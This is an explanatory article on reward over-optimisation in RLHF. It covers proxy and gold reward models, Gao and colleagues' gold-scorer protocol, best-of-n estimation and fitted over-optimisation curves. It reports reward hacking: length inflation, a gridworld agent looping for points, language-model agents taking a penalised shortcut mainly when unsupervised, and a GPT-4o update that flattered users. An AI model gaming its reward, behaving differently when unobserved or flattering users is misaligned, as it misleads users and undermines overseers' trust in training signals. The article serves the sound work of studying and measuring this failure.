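# Measuring reward over-optimisation: how a known gold scorer reveals the gap, and why human preferences hide it

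## What are a proxy and a gold scorer, and what is over-optimisation?

Reward over-optimisation occurs when developers train a language model to earn a high score from an automatic scorer and, past some point, the score keeps rising while the text stops improving and then gets worse. Researchers call the automatic scorer a proxy because it stands in for a judgement that is harder to obtain, usually a human one. To detect over-optimisation, they need a gold scorer, which is a separate scorer that is not used in the optimisation and whose scores they treat as the truth.

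Length is the best-known example. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a small model, Llama-7B, to answer open-ended questions from WebGPT, an OpenAI dataset in which people had compared pairs of answers. Their proxy was a reward model, a language model adapted to score the quality of a response with a single number. It had learned from the comparisons that longer answers usually win. During training, the average answer grew from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230, and the reward rose with it. When the researchers compared answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained; the rest came from writing more. The remaining share varied a good deal with the data, reaching 27% on a set of synthetic dialogues and 53% on technical questions from Stack Exchange.

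Longer answers can be better. Singhal and colleagues also had LLM judges (language models prompted to grade responses) compare the trained model's WebGPT answers with those of the model they had started from. The judges preferred the trained model's answer in 58% of comparisons. A model trained with a reward based only on length reached 56%. Either the answers improved mostly because they were longer, or the judges favour length as the reward model does, a possibility the researchers raise.

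### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

This experiment uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a three-step method that starts from a model that already follows instructions.

First, developers collect comparisons. A person reads a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. Developers use comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good response. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose method others followed, used about 33,000 prompts for this step.

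Second, they train the reward model on the comparisons. Write *x* for the prompt, *y⁺* for the response the person preferred, *y⁻* for the other one and *r* for the reward model's score. Training minimises the pairwise loss

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The loss function converts the difference between the two scores into a probability that a person would prefer the first response, and penalises the reward model when it gave the person's actual choice a low probability. If the preferred response scores one point higher, the predicted probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. The rule for turning scores into probabilities is the Bradley-Terry model. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based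 Reward Modeling* that it comes from matching players in games.

The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding ten points to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so the raw scores of two reward models are not comparable until someone puts them on a common scale. The formula also doesn't separate the reason for a preference from something that merely correlates with it, such as length. In the training data that *RRM* (2024) examined, the longer response was preferred in around 60% of pairs, so a reward model that only counted tokens would get roughly that many comparisons right. The WebGPT reward model of Singhal and colleagues agreed with people on 61.5% of held-out test comparisons, and its scores correlated with length at 0.72.

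Third, developers optimise the language model against the reward model. The language model being optimised is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Optimisation shifts probability towards responses that the reward model scores highly. InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts for this step, and no humans rated the responses.

RLHF is now one of several stages in training leading models, and the proxy can be an LLM judge instead of a reward model. Training against a judge can cause similar problems. In *RLAR* (2026), policies trained against a GPT-5 judge wrote answers 30% longer than policies that learned partly from fixed rules.

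### Optimisation pressure and KL distance

The simpler of the two common ways to optimise against a proxy is best-of-n, which leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. It draws *n* responses to a prompt, scores them all with the proxy and keeps the top one. At *n* = 1 the proxy has no influence. At *n* = 64, a reward model that favours length will often select one of the longest answers. The method is crude but works well. OpenAI reports in a post on the mathematics of best-of-n that best-of-64 beat reinforcement learning on WebGPT, though it required generating 64 answers for each prompt.

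Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In each round, the policy writes responses, the proxy scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. After many rounds, the policy may produce text that the original model would almost never have written, whereas best-of-n can only choose among the original model's responses.

Researchers usually express how much pressure they have applied as a KL distance (short for Kullback-Leibler divergence) between the starting policy π₀ and the optimised policy π:

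$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right].$$

We sample responses from the optimised policy, calculate how many times likelier each has become than under the original policy, and average the natural logarithms of those ratios. The result is measured in nats and is zero if nothing has changed. For example, suppose the new policy gives only responses of a kind that the old one produced once in a thousand tries, and the relative probabilities of those responses stay the same. The distance between the two policies is then ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

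For best-of-n, the KL distance is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which comes to 0.6 nats for *n* = 4, 3.2 for *n* = 64 and 10 for *n* = 60,000. Because the distance grows so slowly with *n*, people who want to optimise harder use reinforcement learning. Developers commonly limit how far reinforcement learning moves the model by subtracting a penalty proportional to the KL distance from the reward. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the weight of that penalty, the WebGPT answers grew to 120 tokens instead of 230.

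KL distance measures how far the policy has moved, not how much good or harm the movement did. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) note in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that a policy can move in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the gold score, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially. They advise against using KL distance to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning, though it works well for comparisons within one method.

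Optimisation pressure is worth tracking because of Goodhart's law, which the post by OpenAI traces to economics. Under this law, the harder people optimise a measure, the less they can trust it to track what they chose it for. The law covers several mechanisms, including noise in the proxy and policies that produce text unlike anything in the proxy's training data.

### Proxy score, human rating and intended quality

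"True quality" needs defining, because a response's proxy score, human rating and intended quality can differ. Suppose someone asks which box on a tax form to fill in. One response names the right box in two sentences, and another takes four paragraphs and names the wrong one. The reward model gives the long response a higher number, which is its proxy score. A rater with two minutes and no copy of the form also picks the long response because it looks thorough, and that judgement is the human rating. Intended quality is how well a response delivers what people want from it. The person asking wanted the right box, so the short response has the higher intended quality.

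In this example the proxy and the rater agree, and both are wrong. The difference between human ratings and intended quality is label error. A reward model that fits the ratings more closely also reproduces this error more closely, which is why Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". The same lecture describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, for which OpenAI used signals that included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version did well on benchmarks and users preferred it in live comparisons, though expert testers said it "felt off". The updated model flattered people and even endorsed one user's claim to be a god. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release.

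A gold scorer is whatever the researcher chooses to treat as the true measure of quality in an experiment. It can be a panel of raters, a program that checks answers against a key, an LLM judge, or a gold reward model, which is a trained model used in place of human labellers. Its scores count as true only within the experiment, and they may be close to the intended quality or far from it.

### Over-optimisation as an event

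Suppose a researcher records the proxy and gold scores at regular intervals as optimisation pressure increases. At first, both scores rise. Then the gold score flattens and eventually falls while the proxy score is still rising. Over-optimisation means optimising past the point where the gold score starts to fall. That point occurs at a particular training step or KL distance, so a developer who could predict it could stop there.

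The proxy-gold gap is the proxy score minus the gold score, with both on the same scale. It typically starts to widen before the gold score starts to fall. While both scores are rising and the proxy score is rising faster, the policy is still improving as measured by the gold scorer. A widening gap is a warning, but stopping at the first sign of one would lose real improvement. The gold score can also level off and stay there. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes runs in which answers keep getting longer while correctness stays flat. The longer answers waste tokens, but this is not over-optimisation by the definition above.

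Two scorers can also disagree without any optimisation. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on a fixed set of answers to school mathematics problems, without training a policy. The oldest model favoured long-winded correct answers. Several newer ones, whose makers had tried to remove that bias, had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one. Such an audit shows where a scorer is weak, but it is a poor guide to what a policy will do when trained against that scorer. One of the newer models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, penalised long answers in the mathematics test. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) used the same model as the proxy for training on chat prompts, and the answers of its smaller policy more than doubled in length.

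Over-optimisation is different from overfitting. A model that overfits has memorised its training examples, so it does well on those and badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy can keep earning high proxy scores on prompts it has never seen. As Lambert explains in the RLHF book's chapter on over-optimisation, the policy really has become better at what the proxy measures, and the fault is in the proxy. The standard test for overfitting, checking the proxy score on held-out prompts, will therefore not reveal over-optimisation.

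### Why the gap is hard to see

Li and colleagues' results show how much the choice of gold scorer matters. They trained two sizes of the Qwen3 model and tested each on two benchmarks that use LLM judges. AlpacaEval corrects its win rate for answer length. Arena-Hard-Auto can also do this, but they used its uncorrected scores.

| Policy | Benchmark | Score before and after | Tokens before and after |
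|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 40.1 → 33.9 | 737 → 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B | Arena-Hard-Auto, uncorrected | 66.6 → 85.8 | 1,139 → 2,374 |
| Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 50.2 → 53.5 | 778 → 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B | Arena-Hard-Auto, uncorrected | 77.2 → 90.6 | 1,171 → 2,343 |

Training lowered the smaller policy's score when AlpacaEval was the gold scorer but raised it substantially when Arena-Hard-Auto was. The benchmarks differ in their prompts as well as in length control, so length control may not explain the whole difference. Two measurements per policy are also too few to show where in training any peak occurred. Still, the proxy score alone would not have revealed the discrepancy between the gold scores.

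Asking people instead is expensive. Gao and colleagues note that an accurate estimate of people's preferences takes many labels, the differences are often small, and tracing a curve means repeating the measurement at many points. By a rough calculation, distinguishing a 52% win rate from 50% at two standard errors takes about 2,500 independent comparisons, so measuring twenty points along a single training run would take about 50,000. Even then, the human ratings would include label error. Intended quality itself often cannot be measured at all; *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the true objective as unobserved.

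Seeing the gap requires a measure of the truth that developers can consult repeatedly during training. If they had a cheap and reliable one, they would train on it directly instead of using a proxy. They build proxies because such a measure is too expensive or does not exist, and this also makes the gap hard to measure.

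## How does fixing the gold scorer in advance make the gap measurable?

To get around this problem, researchers first choose a scorer and treat its scores as the truth, then train a new proxy to imitate it. Because the scorer is a program, they can run it as often as they like.

### Hidden scores in games

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) used this idea before it was applied to language models. It introduced small grid-based games for testing reinforcement learning agents. Each game has a reward function, which the agent learns from, and a performance function, hidden from the agent, which captures what the designers want. In one game the agent should steer a boat around a track, and it earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. An agent that shuffles back and forth over a single tile can earn as many points as one that completes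 laps. The performance function distinguishes the two because it measures net progress around the track.

When both functions use the same units, the difference between them can be easy to interpret. In another game, the agent can take a shortcut across a tile. The visible reward function deducts 30 points for this only if a supervisor is present, while the hidden performance function always deducts them. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits these games with language models as the players and reports an average visible score of 25.8 points and an average hidden score of 12.3. If the penalty is still 30 points, the difference of 13.5 means that the models took the shortcut unsupervised in about 45% of episodes.

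Other early work used a known score to produce the training labels. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) trained agents on people's comparisons of short clips of behaviour. In another version, a program replaced the people and always preferred the clip that had earned more reward in the underlying task.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) explains why such synthetic labels are useful. With them, an agent does badly either because the reward model fits the data poorly or because the agent fails to maximise the learned reward. Human labels add two more possible causes, mislabelling and genuine disagreement with the game's score. In one game, people penalised dying but the official score did not. The same researchers froze some of their reward models, trained agents against them, and plotted the learned reward beside the true score.

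Unlike games, open-ended writing has no built-in score, so anyone repeating this experiment with a language model has to choose how to score the writing.

### The protocol

Gao and colleagues appointed a reward model. Their experiment has five steps.

1. They take the reward model with 6 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained on human comparisons for InstructGPT. This is the gold reward model, and they treat its scores as the truth.
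2. The policy writes pairs of responses to the same prompts. The gold reward model scores both responses in each pair, and the researchers mark the higher-scoring one as preferred. This produces 100,000 comparisons, of which they hold back 10% for testing.
3. They train proxies on the other 90,000 comparisons. The proxies range from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and they learn only which response won, never the gold scores themselves.
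4. They optimise a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against one of the proxies, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning.
5. The gold reward model scores the responses that result. The researchers plot the average proxy and gold scores against KL distance and fit curves to them.

The second and third steps replace the human labellers and leave the rest of RLHF mostly unchanged. As in InstructGPT, the policy starts from a model trained on demonstrations written by people, and the prompts cover a broad range of instructions. The researchers set the KL penalty to zero in most of the reinforcement learning runs.

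The labels record only which response scored higher, so a win by a hundredth of a point gets the same label as a win by three points. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing the labels at random, with the higher-scoring response more likely to win, but the results were noisier. They dropped two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, which predicted the labels barely better than chance.

### What the gold scorer's properties provide

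The gold reward model does not change during the experiment. If it did, a fall in the gold score between two points in training could come from a change in the scorer instead of the policy. Human panels are harder to hold constant, because raters leave, get tired and revise their standards.

The gold reward model can also score any text, including responses that an optimised policy writes after the researchers have collected their labels. A stored set of human judgements can't cover those new responses. The researchers can even go back and score responses from a stage of training that looked interesting only once they had drawn the curve.

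Each gold score is inexpensive, so researchers can score far more responses than people could judge. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses two publicly available gold reward models in a recent version of the protocol. For the best-of-n experiments, each of three policies wrote 256 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, or 768,000 in total. At one minute per response, a person would need 12,800 hours to score them, which is more than six years of full-time work. Each reinforcement learning run added about 30,000 responses, because the policy answered 500 test prompts every 10 steps of a 600-step run.

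A fixed gold scorer gives the same response the same score every time, so the remaining uncertainty comes from which prompts and responses the researchers sampled and from chance differences between training runs. Researchers can also add label noise in known amounts. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) includes experiments with 25% and 35% label noise in the proxies' training data. With human labels, the researchers would have had to estimate how much noise was already there.

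Finally, the gold reward model influences the policy only through the labels used to train the proxy. If the policy were trained directly on gold scores, it would learn to raise them, and a high gold score would no longer be independent evidence. Wang and colleagues faced this problem when they tested audits as a remedy. For a random share of training responses, they replaced the proxy's score with the gold score, in most conditions minus a penalty for responses that the proxy had overrated. Because the gold score was now part of the training target, they evaluated those policies mainly by their win rate, with two other models as judges.

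A second scorer doesn't become a gold scorer just because it is kept out of the optimisation. For *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI trained a "validation reward model" on a separate part of its human comparisons and used it to check responses selected by the main reward model. It predicted human preferences well up to best-of-64, but the researchers expected its scores to be too high at much larger *n*, because it also imitated human preferences imperfectly. A gold scorer can't be wrong in this way, because the experiment has no other standard to judge it against.

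### Truth by stipulation

A reward model from 2022 judges writing imperfectly, but the experiment does not need a perfect judge. Gao and colleagues print the responses that a 12-million-parameter proxy selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Some of these responses appear below.

| *n* | Selected response | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
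| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A muddled description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The tornado shows the proxy making an expensive mistake. The pothole is more interesting, because the gold reward model prefers it to the sponge, which is the right answer. Within the experiment, the pothole is therefore the better response, and a proxy that preferred the sponge would be making an error. (The gold scores also jump about, as they usually do for a single prompt. Gao and colleagues get smooth curves only by averaging over many prompts.)

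The gold scorer doesn't have to measure quality well, because the experiment measures how much is lost when a proxy learns a known target from a limited number of labels and a policy then optimises the proxy. That loss is well defined even if the target is a poor measure of quality. The results should carry over to human preferences if those are about as hard to learn as the gold reward model's. Whether they are depends on how closely the model's preferences resemble people's.

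Statisticians use the same logic in simulation studies. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* (Morris, White and Crowther, 2019) explains that researchers generate the data themselves, so they know the true value of the quantity of interest and can check whether a method recovers it. For example, a researcher can simulate a trial in which a drug lowers blood pressure by five points without believing that any real drug does so.

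The gold protocol is closest to plasmode simulation, which *Simulation study to evaluate when Plasmode simulation is superior to parametric simulation* describes as taking part of the data from real life and specifying the rest. In the gold protocol, a real language model responds to realistic prompts, and the researchers specify only the rule for deciding which response is better.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) apply this reasoning to fiction in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Their gold scorer is a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict which of two stories got more votes on Reddit. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used it to relabel pairs of stories and trained smaller judges on the new labels. The scorer's error rate would make it a weak standard for readers' taste, but it works well enough as a target because the smaller judges' task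 is to imitate the scorer, not the voters. They therefore present their results as relative to this scorer and make no claim about how people would rate the stories.

The same reward model can be the gold scorer in one experiment and the proxy in another. Wang and colleagues used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as one of their two gold reward models, while Li and colleagues used it as their proxy.

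When the gold scorer is declared to be the truth, the labels match it exactly, so the experiment can't show what happens when labellers prefer the wrong response. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

### One batch of responses for every value of *n*

To draw a best-of-n curve, researchers need the average gold score of the winning response at many values of *n*. Estimating each average from its own repeated best-of-n trials is wasteful, because a single trial at *n* = 1,000 requires a thousand responses and a trial at *n* = 999 reuses none of them.

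The *WebGPT* researchers derived a better method, which Gao and colleagues adopted. Draw a single batch of *N* responses to a prompt and score them all with both scorers. Sort them by proxy score, from rank 1 for the lowest to rank *N* for the highest, and write *gᵢ* for the gold score of the response at rank *i*. The estimated gold score of best-of-n is then

$$\hat{G}_n=\sum_{i=n}^{N}\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\;g_i .$$

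The formula averages over all $\binom{N}{n}$ groups of *n* responses that could be formed from the batch. The response at rank *i* is selected from a group if the other *n* − 1 members all come from the *i* − 1 responses ranked below it, which happens in $\binom{i-1}{n-1}$ groups. Its weight is the share of all groups from which it is selected. Each group is a valid sample of best-of-n, so the average is unbiased. Replacing the gold scores with proxy scores gives the proxy's curve from the same batch.

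Suppose a policy writes four responses with proxy scores of 0.2, 0.8, 1.5 and 2.6, and gold scores of 0.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 0.3, respectively. The first response scores lowest on both, but the fourth has the highest proxy score and the second-lowest gold score.

| *n* | Weights on ranks 1 to 4 | Proxy score | Gold score | KL distance (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1.275 | 0.625 | 0 |
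| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 1.93 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 2.325 | 0.525 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 2.6 | 0.30 | 0.64 |

At *n* = 2 there are six possible pairs. The top-ranked response wins three of them, the next wins two and the third wins one, so the gold score is (3 × 0.3 + 2 × 1.2 + 1 × 0.9) / 6 = 0.70. This is better than choosing at random, because the worst response can no longer win. As *n* increases further, the top-ranked response wins more often, which lowers the gold score. The proxy score rises throughout, so over-optimisation begins after *n* = 2.

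The saving is large for bigger batches. Wang and colleagues drew 256 responses per prompt, which give an estimate for every *n* from 1 to 256. Drawing a fresh set for each *n* would take 32,896 responses per prompt. The estimates get noisier as *n* approaches *N*, where each prompt's estimate depends on a single response, so researchers need many prompts to compensate. Reinforcement learning has no equivalent shortcut, because each checkpoint is a different policy and needs new responses.

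The last column uses the KL formula for best-of-n, which has a short derivation. Let *u* be the share of the original policy's responses that the proxy scores below a given response. For a single random draw, *u* is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. For the best of *n* draws, its density is *n u*ⁿ⁻¹, which is also how many times likelier best-of-n makes a response at that position. The KL distance is the average logarithm of this ratio:

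$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\log(n\,u^{\,n-1})\big]=\log n+(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

because log *u* averages −1/*n* under that density.

This derivation assumes that the policy almost never writes the same response twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that in general the formula gives only an upper bound. If a model has just two possible responses, each with probability one half, the true distance never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as *n* increases. When no response has a probability above δ, the formula overestimates the distance by at most 2*n*(*n* − 1)δ. This error is negligible for most answers of a paragraph or more, but it may not be for a riddle that the policy often answers in two words, especially at *n* = 30,000.

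### Putting the scores on one scale

Best-of-n depends only on how the proxy ranks the responses, so, as *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) points out, any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves the selection unchanged. If every proxy score in the four-response example were doubled, the gold score would still be highest at *n* = 2.

The proxy-gold gap is less robust. In the example it is already 0.65 at *n* = 1, before the proxy has selected anything. The proxy may really overrate the policy's responses, or its scores may just have a different zero point, since training on comparisons does not fix one. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) fixes the zero point by making the scores sum to zero.

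Gao and colleagues shift each reward model's scores so that the initial policy's responses average zero. In the example, this means subtracting 1.275 from the proxy scores and 0.625 from the gold scores, so both curves start at zero. At *n* = 4, the proxy score is 1.325, the gold score is −0.325 and the gap is 1.65.

The size of a point is also arbitrary, particularly for proxies whose training labels didn't record how much better the winning response was. Gao and colleagues first rescale the gold scores to have a variance of one. They then use the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the difference between two gold scores into the probability that one response would beat the other. For each proxy, they find the score multiplier that brings its predicted probabilities closest to the gold ones. They do this rescaling after the experiments, so it doesn't affect which responses best-of-n selects.

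Wang and colleagues standardise every scorer instead. They subtract each scorer's average on the responses of their three starting policies, then divide by its standard deviation on the same responses. This gives all scorers the same spread on those responses, however badly they predict the gold score. Gao and colleagues' multiplier shrinks the scores of a weak proxy, because confident predictions from a poor predictor fit the data badly. The same experiment could therefore show a larger gap under one convention than under the other, which makes comparing gaps across papers risky.

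With some scorers, the gap can't be calculated by subtraction. In the experiments of Raychev and colleagues, each judge only picks the better of two stories. The researchers convert these verdicts into Elo ratings, as used in chess, with a separate set for each judge. They can see whether a policy is rising on the proxy's ratings and falling on the gold scorer's, but a difference of 100 points between the two has no meaning.

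### The gap, its growth and the fall in gold score

Even on a common scale, people use "gap" for three quantities that can behave differently. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) separates them. The first is the proxy-gold gap of a policy π, averaged over its responses and written *g*(π). The second is the growth of that gap from the starting policy π₀, *g*(π) − *g*(π₀). The third is the fall in gold score, which is calculated without the proxy's scores. With the original numbers in the four-response example, the gap at *n* = 4 is 2.30, its growth since *n* = 1 is 1.65, and the gold score has fallen by 0.40 from its peak.

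The gap between proxy and gold scores can exist without growing. If the proxy score is always the gold score plus a constant, the two scorers rank all responses identically, so selecting by the proxy does no harm. Wang and colleagues found something close to this. Proxies built from the same model family as the policy overrated its responses by roughly 0.1 standard deviations more than other proxies did, and this extra gap barely changed between *n* = 1 and *n* = 256.

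Equal gaps can also develop in different ways. Wahi constructs a model with five possible responses and applies best-of-n with two proxies. Proxy A overrates two poor responses that the model rarely gives, while proxy B overrates a worthless response that it gives half the time. The figures below are derived from Wahi's numbers, with all scores between 0 and 1.

| | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
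| Gap at *n* = 1 | −0.01 | 0.44 |
| Gap at very large *n* | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Growth of the gap | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Fall in gold score from its peak | 0.58 | 0.31 |

Stopping early would help with proxy A but not with proxy B, even though the final gaps alone make the two look equally bad. Moderate selection with proxy A more than doubles the gold score, from 0.31 to 0.68, before the score collapses, whereas selection with proxy B makes the responses worse from the start. Wahi therefore recommends reporting the proxy and gold scores separately, whatever else a researcher calculates from them.

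The gap can also grow while the gold score hardly falls. In the main reinforcement learning runs by Wang and colleagues, between 41% and 66% of the proxy's gain had no matching gain in the gold score by the end of training, yet the gold score finished at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. They measured that drop on a smoothed curve, because the peak of a noisy curve is partly luck and would exaggerate the fall. In the first run with a Qwen policy and a Qwen proxy, the gold score peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed flat, so almost everything the proxy score gained after that widened the gap.

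## What have measurements against a gold reward model found?

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the average gold score rose, peaked and then fell as optimisation continued, and two numbers were enough to describe each curve. Later work has tested whether the same pattern appears in other settings, whether new labels can delay the fall, and how high the peak can go.

### The fitted curves

The curves use the square root of the KL distance, written *d*. For small changes to a policy, KL distance grows roughly with the square of the change, so *d* grows roughly in proportion to it. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, KL distance rose approximately with the square of the number of training steps, so *d* roughly tracks how long training has run.

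Write *R* for the gain in average gold score over the starting policy. The fitted curves are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

A larger α makes the gold score rise faster, and a larger β bends the curve down sooner. The researchers fit both numbers to the data separately for each optimisation method, so α means something different for best-of-n than for reinforcement learning.

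A curve peaks where its slope is zero. The slope of the best-of-n curve is α − 2β*d*, which is zero at *d* = α/2β. The slope of the reinforcement learning curve is α − β − β log *d*, which is zero when log *d* = α/β − 1. Substituting these distances into the formulas gives the heights of the peaks. (Gao and colleagues label a plot of maximum best-of-n scores with α/2β, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

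| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance *d* at the peak | α/2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold gain at the peak | α²/4β | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance *d* where the gain is back to zero | α/β | exp(α/β) |
| Illustrative coefficients | α = 1, β = 0.2 | α = 1, β = 0.4 |
| Peak in the illustration | 1.25 at *d* = 2.5 | 1.79 at *d* = 4.5 |
| Back to zero in the illustration | *d* = 5 | *d* = 12.2 |

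A gain of zero means that the policy is only as good as it was at the start. In the best-of-n illustration, the gain peaks at 6.25 nats, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 responses. It returns to zero at 25 nats, or about 200 billion responses per prompt. Someone using best-of-n with these coefficients could therefore waste a lot of computing and get slightly worse answers, but couldn't realistically undo the whole improvement. Reinforcement learning can undo it, because each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced.

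The logarithm in the second formula is an empirical choice. It gives the curve an infinite slope at *d* = 0, so the formula must be wrong very close to the starting policy. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log *d* with log(1 + *d*), which made the slope finite but predicted scores at larger distances substantially worse. They also tried a power of *d* with an adjustable exponent, and the best fits had small exponents, for which a power law closely resembles the logarithmic formula.

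"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" did not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score. The score rose roughly linearly with *d*, but a fitted line predicted it poorly, and extrapolations to larger KL distances were too low. The fitted gold curves therefore don't give a formula for the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

An imperfect proxy does not always produce a peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the true score has at most one turning point as *n* increases. The curve can then take four shapes: a steady rise, a steady fall, a rise followed by a fall, or a fall followed by a rise. As Wahi points out, we cannot predict which will occur just from knowing that a proxy is imperfect. The best-of-n formula can produce all four, depending on the signs of α and β. Gao and colleagues found a peak because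 both values were positive in their data.

### Predicting the score at *n* = 60,000

Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula when they had seen data only up to *n* = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran an experiment up to *n* = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. This is a stricter test than fitting existing data, because a formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many curves.

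The test extended the curve less far than a 60-fold increase in responses might suggest, because the increase raised *d* only from 2.4 to 3.2. For reinforcement learning, the researchers fitted the curve to the early part of each run and checked it against the rest, but they had already seen complete runs when they chose the formula. They also report visually similar results on WebGPT, though their fitted curves all come from the InstructGPT setting.

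### Larger proxies and more labels

Larger proxies gave better results. With the policy and amount of training data fixed, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every proxy, and only β fell as the proxy grew. In the illustration above, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 would raise the peak from 1.8 to 3.1 and move it from *d* = 4.5 to *d* = 10.3, so a modest change in β can greatly affect how far a developer can safely train.

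More labels also raised the gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, although the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size learned very little. Gao and colleagues checked whether too few training steps were the cause by training some of these proxies for four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons.

| Training data | Loss on held-out comparisons |
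|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 0.693 |
| 2,000 comparisons, seen once | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons, seen four times | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons, seen once | 0.655 |

Repeating the same comparisons hardly lowered the loss and did not change the gold score after optimisation, while adding new comparisons helped substantially. Larger proxies did not need noticeably fewer labels to pass the threshold of 2,000. This contradicted other internal results at OpenAI, so the threshold may be specific to this experiment.

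Label accuracy also matters. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) added 15% label noise to the training data of a 1.1-billion-parameter proxy, and gold scores fell for every optimisation method it tested.

A proxy's held-out loss depends on both its size and its data. If that loss alone predicted how well the proxy withstands optimisation, a developer could check the proxy before training against it. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal losses are about equally robust, whatever combination of size and data produced the loss. But small differences in loss are a poor guide to robustness. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compared several proxies with 44 million parameters each. The one with the highest loss did not over-optimise under best-of-n, while some with lower losses did.

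### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues found little difference in over-optimisation between policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, both optimised against a 12-million-parameter proxy. Their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same throughout, even though one might expect a more capable policy to find the proxy's mistakes sooner. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. A 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results.

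This is only partly reassuring, because two policy sizes are not enough to establish a trend and both models are tiny by current standards. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may no longer hold once policies are capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They thought their own policies could not do this.

### The KL penalty and early stopping

Gao and colleagues also tested whether a KL penalty prevents over-optimisation by varying its weight while training a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size. At any KL distance, the gold score was the same regardless of the penalty's weight. A heavier penalty only made the policy settle at a shorter distance, so stopping a run without a penalty at that distance would have produced the same gold score.

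The proxy score did depend on the penalty. At a given KL distance, penalised policies had higher proxy scores and therefore a wider proxy-gold gap, so they can't be identical to early-stopped policies, even if the gold reward model rates them equally. When someone asked about this difference under a post about the paper by its first author, leogao, the reply was a guess that penalised runs need many more steps to reach the same distance and that the extra steps may do "something weird". The researchers had based the comparison with early stopping on overlapping gold curves and had not measured how similar the two kinds of policy were.

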